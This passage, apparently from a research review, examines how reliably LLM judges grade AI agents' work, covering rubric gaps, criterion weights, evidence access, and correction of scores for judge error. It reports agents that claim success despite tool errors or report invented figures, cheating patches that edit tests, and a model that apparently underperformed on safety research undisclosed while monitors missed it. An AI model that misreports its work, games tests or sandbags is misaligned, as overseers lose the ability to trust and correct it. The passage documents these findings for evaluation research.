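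| Benchmark | Judge | F1 against experts | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | |
| PRBench | o4-mini | 0.80 | 0.81 between two experts |
| PaperBench | o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.49 for random marks |

The figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differ and PaperBench averages its results over papers. The PRBench judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, and the kappas were also close, at 0.60 for the judge and 0.59 for the experts. PaperBench describes its judge as less accurate than an expert, but the judge costs about $66 per submission, while an expert may need tens of hours to grade one.

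The HealthBench figure comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which repeated OpenAI's check on a sample and got almost the same result. The check covers only 34 criteria, each shared by many conversations. When the same study used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, so the check provides no direct evidence about most of the marks.

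In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer judges in April and May 2026. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items. Each contains one piece of an agent's work, one criterion and a human label saying whether the work meets it. Of these items, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 843 concern coding agents' trajectories, which average 49,400 tokens.

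Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours. Because 83% of the criteria in the coding set were met, the researchers used balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria in each set.

| | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
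| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |

The human reference is the average of the two groups' scores against the final labels. This slightly favours the people, because when the two groups agreed, their answer normally became the final label. The best judges still scored close to the human reference.

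But the researchers had first removed the ambiguous and unverifiable criteria, about 6% of the original pool. One example was a requirement to use the "most up-to-date" information, which nobody can check unless the task fixes a date or a source. They also dropped criteria that depended on taste or combined several conditions. The result therefore shows that good judges can apply clear criteria, but not that work meeting those criteria is correct.

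### Where judges slip on clear criteria

In the research reports, most judges found criteria about logic and facts harder to mark than those about format. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic. In the coding runs, the hardest categories were correct tool use and compliance with project or system rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on planning and 72.1% on tool use. A judge often has to combine evidence from many places in a long record to mark these criteria.

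Peng and colleagues give an example condensed from a real item. A coding agent has hidden instructions not to reveal passwords or mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses but explains that the rule forbids sharing it. The criterion is that the agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge marks the criterion as met because the agent protected the key, even though it revealed the rule.

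Judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or by adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, made mostly different errors. On average, two models' errors overlapped by only 16% in research and 21% in coding. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding runs but lenient about research reports.

Telling a judge to be strict had mixed effects. On the coding runs, instructing the judge to require explicit and complete evidence raised balanced accuracy by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, but lowered it by 9.2 points for the stronger Kimi K2.6.

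Asking the judge about each criterion separately is expensive, since ten criteria for an average coding run require it to read almost half a million tokens. Developers can save money by asking about several criteria in one call. For research reports, this changed accuracy only slightly, sometimes for the better. For coding runs, every model tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points.

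Developers can also ask the judge the same question several times and take the majority verdict. This helped more with coding runs than with research reports, and most of the gain came within the first three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Peng and colleagues tested prompts, batching and voting on a fifth of the benchmark, using six models that didn't include the three named above, so the best judges may respond differently.

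Small error rates add up over a rubric. If a judge is right on 95% of criteria and its errors are independent, it will mark all 20 criteria of a rubric correctly only 36% of the time. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers that had met every criterion before the researchers edited them to violate one. Judging each criterion separately, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified that violation and no others in 27% of cases, and Llama 3.1 405B did so in 34%. Many of these errors would change a score by only a few points, but an error on the decisive criterion could change the result.

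### When the decisive criterion is missing

A rubric's omissions are hard to notice just by reading it. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an invented request to add a column of totals to one sheet of a workbook and leave the other sheets alone. The rubric requires a column labelled "Total", the correct sum in each row and no changes to other sheets. One agent writes formulas, and another calculates the same numbers and pastes them in. Both get full marks, but a pasted total will be wrong as soon as someone changes a figure in that row. Comparing the two workbooks side by side makes the omission obvious.

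In the RubricCraft method, several agents attempt the task, a judge grades the attempts, and a model looks for important differences between them that no criterion covers. RubricCraft then adds or rewrites criteria and grades the attempts again. The researchers tested the finished rubrics on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench 2, with workbooks by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They counted a workbook as wrong if fewer than 80% of the requested cells matched the reference.

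A GPT-5.6 Sol judge that could inspect the workbooks passed 42.6% of the wrong ones when it used a rubric written only from the task and the original workbook. With the RubricCraft rubrics, it passed 29.5%. It also failed none of the 190 workbooks that the benchmark's checker accepted. But the model that wrote the RubricCraft rubrics had seen how the reference workbook differed from the original. Its first drafts did about as well as the repaired rubrics, so most of the improvement probably came from seeing the answer and from better instructions for writing rubrics.

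The false pass rates include passes caused by missing criteria and by misjudged ones, and some reference workbooks were wrong, so the true rates are uncertain. Comparing attempts also cannot reveal a mistake that every agent makes. In one experiment, a repaired rubric accepted an error that all three models made.

Models also leave out much of what experts consider important. Qian and colleagues had a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, write rubrics for health questions and other tasks. These covered 41% to 57% of the experts' criteria, depending on how the model generated its rubrics and which model compared them with the experts'. A stronger model might cover more.

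Leaving out the criteria that are hardest to check can change a score a lot. PaperBench has three kinds of criteria: whether the code appears to implement the method, whether it runs, and whether it reproduces the paper's result. A cheaper version of the benchmark keeps only the first kind. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one, and its scores on individual papers were only weakly correlated between the two.

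### When easy criteria outweigh the decisive one

Wrong work can outscore correct work even when the rubric contains the right criterion and the judge marks it correctly. Suppose the rubric for the company valuation has nine surface criteria worth 1 point each, such as clear labels, a stated discount rate and a chart. A tenth criterion, worth 3 points, is that the terminal value uses the final year's cash flow. The faulty workbook fails the tenth but meets the other nine, so it scores 9. Another agent's workbook is plain and meets only four of the surface criteria, but its valuation is right, so it scores 7.

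| | Surface criteria met | Decisive criterion | Weighted sum | Fail if the decisive criterion is unmet | Cap at 60% if it is unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, wrong workbook | 9 of 9 | unmet | 9 / 12 = 75% | fail | 60% |
| Plain, right workbook | 4 of 9 | met | 7 / 12 = 58% | 58% | 58% |

The weighted sum ranks the wrong workbook well above the right one, even though the decisive criterion counts three times as much as any other. If the decisive criterion had a weight of 5, the two would tie. It would need a weight above 9, more than the other nine criteria combined, to guarantee that every right workbook beats every wrong one.

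Expert-written rubrics often have weights that let an answer score highly despite failing an essential criterion. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 of these rubrics, half from GDPval and half from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. A panel decided which criteria were essential. An answer that failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight would keep 95% of the score on average. In ten of the 48 rubrics where the researchers could compare weights with the panel's ratings, the less essential criteria tended to have higher weights.

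GPT-5.5 played all five expert roles on the panel, so these results depend on a language model's judgment of what matters. The 95% is also a worst case and partly reflects the length of the rubrics. When a rubric has many essential criteria, no single one can have much of the weight, and failing one may not make the work wrong.

*Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing rubrics automatically, tries to prevent the problem with a "negative test". For each criterion, the system checks whether an answer could meet it and still be wrong on the central question. If so, it drops the criterion or gives it only a minor weight. All nine surface criteria for the valuation would fail this test. But many criteria with minor weights, such as these nine, can still add up to more than the decisive one.

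Qian and colleagues found that how the marks were combined made little difference. Across four ways of weighting and grouping the same criteria, the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher changed by less than two percentage points. None of the four methods failed an answer for missing a decisive criterion, so the experiment does not test that rule.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does use such rules. It consists of 100 coding tasks that experienced engineers wrote for codebases they know. Each task has a weighted rubric in which most criteria are tests that run the code. An engineer can also mark a criterion as a "blocker", which caps the score, for example at 60%, if the work fails it. Fourteen tasks also have "gates", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and failing one of these reduces the score to zero. A cap has to be low enough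 to work, and in the valuation example a cap of 60% would still leave the wrong workbook slightly ahead.

A rule that fails any work missing the decisive criterion also has drawbacks. It gives no credit for work that is nearly right and makes the result depend on a single mark. If the judge wrongly decides that a perfect workbook uses the wrong year, the weighted sum falls from 100% to 75%, but the strict rule rejects the workbook. If the judge overlooks the wrong year in the faulty workbook, it scores 100% even under the strict rule. Someone also has to decide in advance what is decisive, which is easier for a valuation than for open-ended legal advice.

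Stricter rules also make it harder to compare weak agents. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full marks on 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a benchmark that passed only perfect work would barely separate them. Partial credit separates them better. Gemini 3.8 Flash gets 40.0%, a clear lead over the rest of the group, and the weakest of the four gets 32.2%.

Vrdoljak and colleagues also test the grader on work whose quality they already know. Every task's reference solution has to score 100%, and an unchanged codebase has to score zero. For 30 tasks, the grader also has to reject patches designed to cheat, such as ones that recognise the test inputs or edit the tests. A similar check would have exposed the flaw in the valuation rubric, because a workbook with a deliberate error in the terminal value would have scored 75%.

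### What rubrics make possible

A rubric lets people inspect the scoring standard before anyone uses it. Independent experts reviewed PRBench's criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. Aich and colleagues could look for misplaced weights only because the rubrics listed the weights. When a judge returns just an overall score, nobody can check in the same way how much a chart counted compared with a formula. Even with written criteria, a judge may not follow them. Judges in QEDBench gave nearly the same marks under a different rubric.

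Partial credit also shows differences that an all-or-nothing check hides. SpreadsheetBench 2's checker accepts a workbook only if every requested cell matches the reference and almost nothing else has changed. In the *RubricCraft* experiment, it gave all three agents the same result on 225 of the 259 tasks, while rubrics separated the best agent from the worst by at least 12.5 points on about 44% of the tasks. When two workbooks for the same task had clearly different shares of correct cells, the RubricCraft rubrics tied them or ranked the worse one higher 34% of the time, compared with 54% for the simpler rubrics.

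A rubric can help people find out why two graders disagree. One task asked agents to replace typed-in numbers with formulas in a model of a leveraged buyout, the purchase of a company mainly with borrowed money. An agent linked one cell to another that held the same value, 0.053. The benchmark's checker required that cell and some others to stay the same, and it failed the workbook because they had changed. The judge gave the workbook full marks because one criterion in its rubric accepted equivalent links. A reviewer can check that criterion and that cell to decide which grader was right.

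Sometimes the reference workbook is wrong. Hasanbeig and colleagues had AI agents audit 19 cases in which attempts by three different models had led to rubric changes. The agents compared each change with the cells where the attempts differed from the reference, and concluded that the reference was wrong in 11 of the 19 cases.

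## What the judge sees of an agent's work

Even a capable judge with the right criterion in its rubric will miss an error if it never receives the evidence. A written proof is all on the page, but much of an agent's work is in files, databases, sent messages and web pages, and the developer decides how much of it the judge receives. *Agent-as-a-Judge* points out that a judge without the evidence has to rely on its prior expectations and may mark down a valid approach it does not know.

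Developers use four main set-ups. This is what each would reveal about the faulty valuation workbook from the first section:

| What the judge gets | What it can find out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's final message | The agent's own description of the method and the $556 million result | Everything in the workbook |
| The trajectory | The commands that wrote the formulas, and the results the agent saw | The state of the finished file, if the agent never displayed it |
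| Text extracted from the files | Labels and displayed numbers | Formulas, links between cells, and layout |
| The files themselves, with tools to run checks | The formula, the cell it points to, and a recalculated value | Anything the judge does not think to check |

### Reading only the final message

The simplest set-up gives the judge only the user's request and the agent's last reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested it on a simulated customer-support desk. A script handled 100 requests correctly by verifying the customer, looking up the order, reading the refund policy, checking eligibility, then paying the refund or escalating the case, and replying. Mohammadi then made 300 runs with one planted fault each. In 200 of them, the reply was the same as in the correct run. For instance, an agent that skips the eligibility check but refunds the right amount sends the customer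 the same message as one that did the check.

A judge running on Qwen2.5 14B, a small open model, flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, because it received the same text in both cases and could not tell them apart. A developer who tested the judge only on faulty runs could have mistaken these rates for partial success.

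With the full trajectory and an instruction to check every step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instruction mattered as well as the trajectory. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked only about the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100.

The judge that checked every step often missed problems in the reply itself. In 50 other runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. The experiment used simple faults and a scripted task, so judges will probably do worse on long, untidy runs.

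### What a trajectory leaves out

A full trajectory doesn't show everything either. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to email a slide deck to a group. The agent sends the right deck to the right group, and the trajectory looks like routine internal email. But the group includes an address outside the organisation. A judge that reads only the trajectory finds no harm, because it would have to look up the group's members to see that address.

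The agent writes part of the trajectory, including its explanations and claims of success. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) notes that a judge without evidence of the final state can assess only what the agent recorded. The agent's account may be incomplete. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

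Often, though, the evidence is in the trajectory but nobody uses it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The study found that independent judges and fresh checks of the environment were the two kinds of safeguard that could reach most of the errors.

A judge can overlook such evidence too, especially if the run ends with a confident message. On one airline task from τ-bench, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent reported that it had booked the flight. A judge with a general-purpose rubric passed the run. Researchers call it over-crediting when a judge passes a failed run because it reads like a successful one.

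In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (August 2026), Quinn, Dylan and colleagues tried to reduce over-crediting by improving the judge's rubric. They showed a model the runs that the judge had got wrong, with the true results, and asked it to revise the criteria. The new rubric directed the judge to concrete evidence, such as tool errors, failed logins and whether the agent had completed the request.

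On 52 failed τ-bench runs, false passes fell from nine to six, a drop of a third that the paper describes as roughly half. With either rubric, the judge passed only two of the ten successful runs, and the gain in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. On 47 failed runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22. Quinn and colleagues used the same small model, Qwen2.5 7B, as both agent and judge, so the new rubric might help a stronger judge more, or might be unnecessary.

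### Four judges on the same banking tasks

The bankers' verdicts described in the first section, on 2,464 criteria from 24 tasks, form a benchmark called BankerVerifierBench, which Dücker and colleagues published in November 2026. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5 did the work once for each task, producing files such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The researchers then compared four judge designs on the same work:

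- AutoRubric reads the full trajectory, including tool calls and their results, but cannot open the files.
- Archipelago compares the workspace before and after the run, and reads text extracted from the files that changed.
- Agent-as-a-Judge, a 2025 design that shares its name with the 2026 paper cited above, finds and reads files with its own tools, following a workflow that its designers fixed in advance.
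- Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, is itself an agent. It works in the same environment as the agent it grades, and chooses for each criterion which files to open and which calculations to run. It works on a copy, so it cannot alter what it is grading.

All four ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The main measure is F1 on unmet criteria. A judge that marked every criterion as met would score zero, and one that marked every criterion as unmet would score 0.504.

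| Judge | F1 on unmet criteria | Wrong verdicts | Cost of grading all 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.864 | 9.2% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | 0.852 | 10.3% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | below 0.864 | 11.1% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.702 | 18.5% | $53.25 |

Gandalf's lead over Archipelago could be due to chance, so extracted text seems to preserve most of the evidence needed to judge these criteria. But Archipelago's results depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.4, its F1 fell to 0.765 while Gandalf's rose to 0.892, because Archipelago became much stricter and wrongly failed about a quarter of the criteria that the work had met.

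Agent-as-a-Judge could open files and still made the most mistakes, so file access alone was not enough. The four designs differ in several ways, including their prompts, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the evidence. Dücker and colleagues built both the benchmark and the best-performing judge, and they used only one run per task.

The costs differ so much partly because AutoRubric sends the whole trajectory again for every criterion. With GPT-5.4, grading a single task this way cost $189, and the researchers stopped the test. Gandalf grades about half of a task's criteria in one session, so it can reuse what it has already read. Smaller batches raised its F1 only slightly, to 0.880 with 16 criteria per session, and cost about two and a half times as much. AutoRubric's grading cost more than five times as much as the agents' work, which had cost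 $14.36.

Changing the model inside Gandalf changed the kind of mistake it made. The error rates below follow from the counts that Dücker and colleagues report:

| Model in Gandalf | F1 on unmet criteria | Unmet criteria passed | Met criteria failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 14% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.849 | 3% | 16% |

The F1 scores of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol are not significantly different, but Gemini 3 Flash passed about five times as many unmet criteria. A bank that mainly wants to avoid false passes should choose GPT-6.1 Sol, although the bank would have to recheck more good work.

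### Tracing a value across files

Dücker and colleagues sorted the criteria by the kind of check they require. These are the shares of wrong verdicts for six of the nine kinds, again with Gemini 3 Flash:

| What the judge has to check | Gandalf | Archipelago | AutoRubric | Agent-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stated figure matches the brief or source | 4.8% | 5.3% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| The required sections and files exist | 4.9% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
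| A calculated figure is right | 7.0% | 9.0% | 11.8% | 19.3% |
| Signs and accounting conventions are right | 10.9% | 13.0% | 16.2% | 23.9% |
| A value matches across sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 14.1% | 28.8% |
| Fonts, colours and layout are right | 16.1% | 16.2% | 17.0% | 25.0% |

AutoRubric does well when one recorded command shows whether a criterion was met, such as the command that creates a required section, but worse when the criterion depends on how the finished file turned out.

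Every design had difficulty tracing a value from one place to another. Suppose the agent also makes a slide that gives the company's value as $556 million. The slide matches the workbook's summary sheet, and the summary matches the valuation sheet. To find the mistake, the judge has to trace the value back to the terminal value formula and notice that the formula uses the fourth year. A judge that stops after one match will pass the work. Gandalf could open every file and follow every formula, but it did slightly worse at this than the two designs that couldn't. Dücker and colleagues conclude that access to the environment alone does not solve this problem.

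Access made a much bigger difference on the second dataset, OpenClaw, where agents manage calendars, send messages and make bookings for individual users. The evidence for its 396 criteria is often a change in an app rather than a file. Gandalf's verdicts were wrong 5.3% of the time and Archipelago's 21.8%. Nearly all of Archipelago's errors were false fails, and it rejected half of the criteria that the agents had met. A judge that receives only a snapshot of the files may find no sign of a message that an agent sent, and conclude that the agent never sent it.

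AutoRubric did much better, probably because the trajectory records the call that sends a message. It got 7.6% of its verdicts wrong and cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf. The best source of evidence therefore depends on the task. The OpenClaw dataset is not public, so other researchers can't repeat this comparison.

### When more guidance and tools made no difference

Dücker and colleagues also tested whether Gandalf needed two extras. One was a page of guidance on banking conventions and how to inspect the files. The other was access to the agent's special tools, such as those for market data and company filings. They tried all four combinations:

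| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| With the special tools | 0.877 | 0.881 |
| Without the special tools | 0.873 | 0.877 |

The differences in F1 are too small to show any effect. The guidance did make Gandalf stricter, but the extra false alarms it raised offset the extra unmet criteria it found.

The extras may have been redundant, because the agents had already copied the data they retrieved into the workspace, where Gandalf could read it. Many criteria also state the expected answer, such as a figure within 5% of $102.1 billion. Gandalf could open the files and run calculations in every version, so the test did not measure how much access to the files matters.

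RewardKit, another judge that works inside the agent's environment, gave a similar result. With GPT-5.4 Mini, it scored 0.885 with its default inputs and 0.884 after the researchers added the task instruction, the trajectory, the special tools and the guidance. Dücker and colleagues think both judges get most of their accuracy from opening the files and choosing their own checks.

### Judging web agents from the last page

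Agents that use websites leave a long series of screenshots, and early judges looked at only a few of them. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is a starting point for measuring these judges. Experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five web benchmarks, recording whether the agent had succeeded, caused unwanted side effects or got stuck in a loop.

None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but missed 44% of the successful runs. All the models are now old.

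Lù and colleagues also varied what they showed a GPT-4o Mini judge of the last page. Its precision was 64.5% with a screenshot, 61.5% with a text description of the page's elements, and 62.1% with both. Extra evidence can therefore lower a weak judge's precision. When the same judge reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time.

A judge that sees only the last page cannot check what happened earlier. If an agent adds an unwanted warranty to an order and the final page shows only a confirmation number, the run looks like a success.

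### The Universal Verifier: matching screenshots to criteria

In April 2026, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, presented a judge that uses screenshots from the whole run. They call it the Universal Verifier. It works in these steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing the run.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
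3. The software keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, for example the top five.
4. A model extracts the evidence from those screenshots.
5. The judge scores the criteria, and the screenshots overrule the agent's own claims.
6. Separate checks look for side effects and decide whether the user got what they asked for.

In one task, the agent had to look up which men's face wash GQ or Men's Health rated best and order it from Amazon. Screenshots of the magazine articles were scored as highly relevant to identifying the product, and later ones from Amazon as highly relevant to progress towards the purchase, so the judge could assess each criterion from a few relevant images. Older judges put many screenshots into one prompt or used only the last few. The newer method needs many model calls, 65 in a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

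The judge also scores the agent's work against the rubric from its actions alone, before using the screenshots. If the two sets of scores differ, the agent may have made something up. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%. The agent had opened the paper's abstract, which gives 2.8%.

An answer can also be unsupported without contradicting any screenshot. One task asked for the highest-ranked team in the Western Conference of ice hockey's NHL. The agent checked only one of the conference's two divisions, Central. The leader of that division is a plausible answer and may be correct, but the agent had seen nothing that ruled out a team from the other division, Pacific. The Universal Verifier's rules count this as a failure. To apply them, a judge has to notice that the agent never opened a page it needed, which is much harder than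 finding a mistake on a page it did open.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

Rosset and colleagues give each run two scores. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned for carrying out the task well. The outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Process and outcome scores can differ when something outside the agent's control gets in the way. If a user asks for a pair of shoes that is out of stock, an agent that finds the right page and reports the problem gets full marks for process but fails on outcome, because the user has no shoes. A single score would either reward the agent for a purchase that never happened or penalise it because the shop had no stock. Developers can use the outcome score to measure how often users get what they need and the process score to find the agent's mistakes.

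### Badly written criteria

According to Rosset and colleagues, better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in the judge's agreement with people. Language models wrote the rubrics, and early versions often included requirements the user had never mentioned. One task asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket prices, a link to the event and links to Spotify. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. After the researchers removed the three invented criteria, it earned 5 of 6 and passed.

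Under other criteria, an agent lost points twice for the same mistake. One agent had to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest surname. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then looked up Timberlake's net worth correctly. If the rubric also treats the lookup as wrong, the agent loses points again. Under the new rules, each step is scored in light of the information the agent had at that point. This applies only to the process score, since the user still gets the wrong answer.

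Some criteria should count only sometimes. If the user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic ones are unavailable, the rubric should not require both. The Universal Verifier marks such criteria as conditional and drops those that don't apply. It also separates writing the rubric from scoring. When one model call did both, the model tended to write criteria that fitted what the agent had done.

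### Fewer false passes, but many false fails

Rosset and colleagues compared their judge with two older ones on CUAVerifierBench, a set of human-labelled runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs and an outside team labelled 106. These are the error rates for outcomes:

| Judge | Model | False pass rate, 140 runs | False pass rate, 106 runs | False fail rate, 140 runs | False fail rate, 106 runs |
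|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

In their original forms, the older judges passed at least 45% of the failed runs in the set of 140 and at least 22% in the other set, while the Universal Verifier passed 1% and 8%. Part of this advantage comes from its newer model, though Rosset and colleagues attribute it to the design instead. On the 140 runs, giving WebVoyager the newer model cut its false pass rate from 45% to 10%. The new design lowered the rate further on both sets, but it also rejected nearly a third of the successful runs.

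The 1% may be too low, because the researchers repeatedly tested versions of their judge on those 140 runs during development. The outside team's labels are also biased in the Universal Verifier's favour, because the annotators first judged each run on their own but could change their minds after seeing its verdict. They changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. Against their original labels, the judge's false pass rate was still only 5%, but its false fail rate was 62%.

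Many of the changes were probably right. One task asked for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set the right filters, and an annotator was inclined to trust it, but the judge flagged a cheaper car in the results. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. The annotator later wrote that they had given too much credit to work that looked mostly correct. People can also score by impression, so checking a judge against their labels may miss some of its false passes.

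The choice of judge can change an agent's published score considerably. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original judge gave an agent running on GPT-5 a success rate of 90.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 71.0%. The true rate may lie between these figures, since the original judge passes too many failures and the Universal Verifier rejects many successes.

### Planted errors in research agents' work

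Research agents search for sources and write long reports, and it is often unclear what a perfect report would contain. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting errors in runs and reports by strong agents, changing one step or passage in each. Two annotators checked that the altered version contained the intended error and that the original did not. The benchmark, REFLECT, has 140 errors in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports.

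A judge scored the two versions separately and was correct only if it gave the original a higher score. GPT-OSS-120B did best on reasoning errors, with 45.7% correct, and GPT-5.3 Codex did best on tool errors (54.5%) and report errors (47.5%). Claude Opus 4.7 was correct on 19.3% of the reasoning errors, 53.0% of the tool errors and 35.0% of the report errors.

Ties count as misses in these figures, so a judge can fall below 50% without doing worse than guessing. A judge that gives a long report 8 out of 10 both with and without one false claim gets no credit, even though it never preferred the worse version. The low figures therefore show that a small error often doesn't lower the overall score a judge gives.

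Judging one step or passage at a time helped a lot. These are the results when the judges used a rubric:

| Judge | Reasoning: whole run | Reasoning: step by step | Report: whole | Report: passage by passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |

Local errors are easier to notice in smaller pieces of the work, but judges that saw the whole work were better at finding errors that depend on context, such as a report that drifts away from the question. A developer may need to have judges check both the pieces and the whole. Judges also did worse when they had to pick the original from among several altered versions, particularly when comparing whole runs.

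### Why the results differ so much

The best judges score about 90% or more on RuVerBench but around 50% on REFLECT, and much of that gap comes from differences between the tests. In RuVerBench, a judge decides whether the work meets one clear criterion, while in REFLECT it has to give a lower overall score because of a single planted error, which is usually much harder.

Precision, the main metric in AgentRewardBench, depends on how often the agents succeed. Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. If 80 of 100 runs succeed, it passes 72 successes and two failures, so its precision is 97%. If only 20 succeed, the same judge passes 18 successes and eight failures, and its precision is 69%.

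Only 27% of the runs in AgentRewardBench were successful. GPT-4o, the judge with the highest precision, passed 83.1% of the successful runs. Its precision was 69.8%, so about 30% of the runs it passed had failed. But if 27% of the runs used for testing were also successful, it passed only roughly 14% of the failed runs.

The people who label the runs also set different standards. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent had to find a listing whose picture was a screenshot from a desktop computer, but it chose one from a phone. Under the original labels, a judge that rejected this run would have counted as wrong.

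Finally, some criteria contain most of the answer. If a criterion states that a figure should be close to $102.1 billion, the judge only has to find the agent's figure and compare the two. When an agent values a company that nobody has valued before, the rubric can't include the number, so the judge has to work it out from the files.

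## What a score from an unreliable judge can tell

How far to trust a judge's verdicts depends on both its error rates and the base rate, the share of the work that is correct. For example, a judge might pass 95% of correct solutions and 38% of wrong ones. The 38% is GPT-5.2 Pro's false pass rate on the QEDBench proofs. The 95% is an assumption, but the pass rates that Gonzalez and colleagues report imply a similar figure for that judge, about 91%.

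### The same judge on easy and hard tasks

Suppose this judge grades three sets of 1,000 solutions:

| Correct solutions in the set | Correct ones passed | Wrong ones passed | Total passed | Share of passes that are right | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (hard tasks) | 95 | 342 | 437 | 22% | 99% |
| 500 | 475 | 190 | 665 | 71% | 93% |
| 900 (easy tasks) | 855 | 38 | 893 | 96% | 58% |

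On the easy tasks, a pass is nearly always right, mainly because most of the solutions were correct to begin with. The overall score of 89.3% is also close to the true 90%, because the 38 false passes almost cancel the 45 false fails. On the hard tasks, 900 solutions are wrong, so false passes outnumber the correct solutions that pass by more than three to one. The score is 43.7%, over four times the true figure.

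The judge is still useful on the hard tasks as a filter. A developer could throw away the 563 rejected solutions and lose only five correct ones, but someone would have to check the 437 that passed.

### Correcting the score

If the developer knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the base rate. Call the base rate b, the observed pass rate p and the false pass rate f. The true pass rate, t, is the share of correct work that passes. All passes come from either correct or wrong work, so:

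p = b × t + (1 − b) × f

Solving for b gives:

b = (p − f) / (t − f)

For the hard tasks, this is (43.7 − 38) / (95 − 38) = 5.7 / 57 = 10%. For the easy ones, it is (89.3 − 38) / 57 = 90%.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated a judge that passed 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, with 1,000 judged answers and another 200 that experts had also checked. The 95% confidence intervals around the corrected score contained the true value about 95% of the time. The intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except when the share of correct answers was near the level at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

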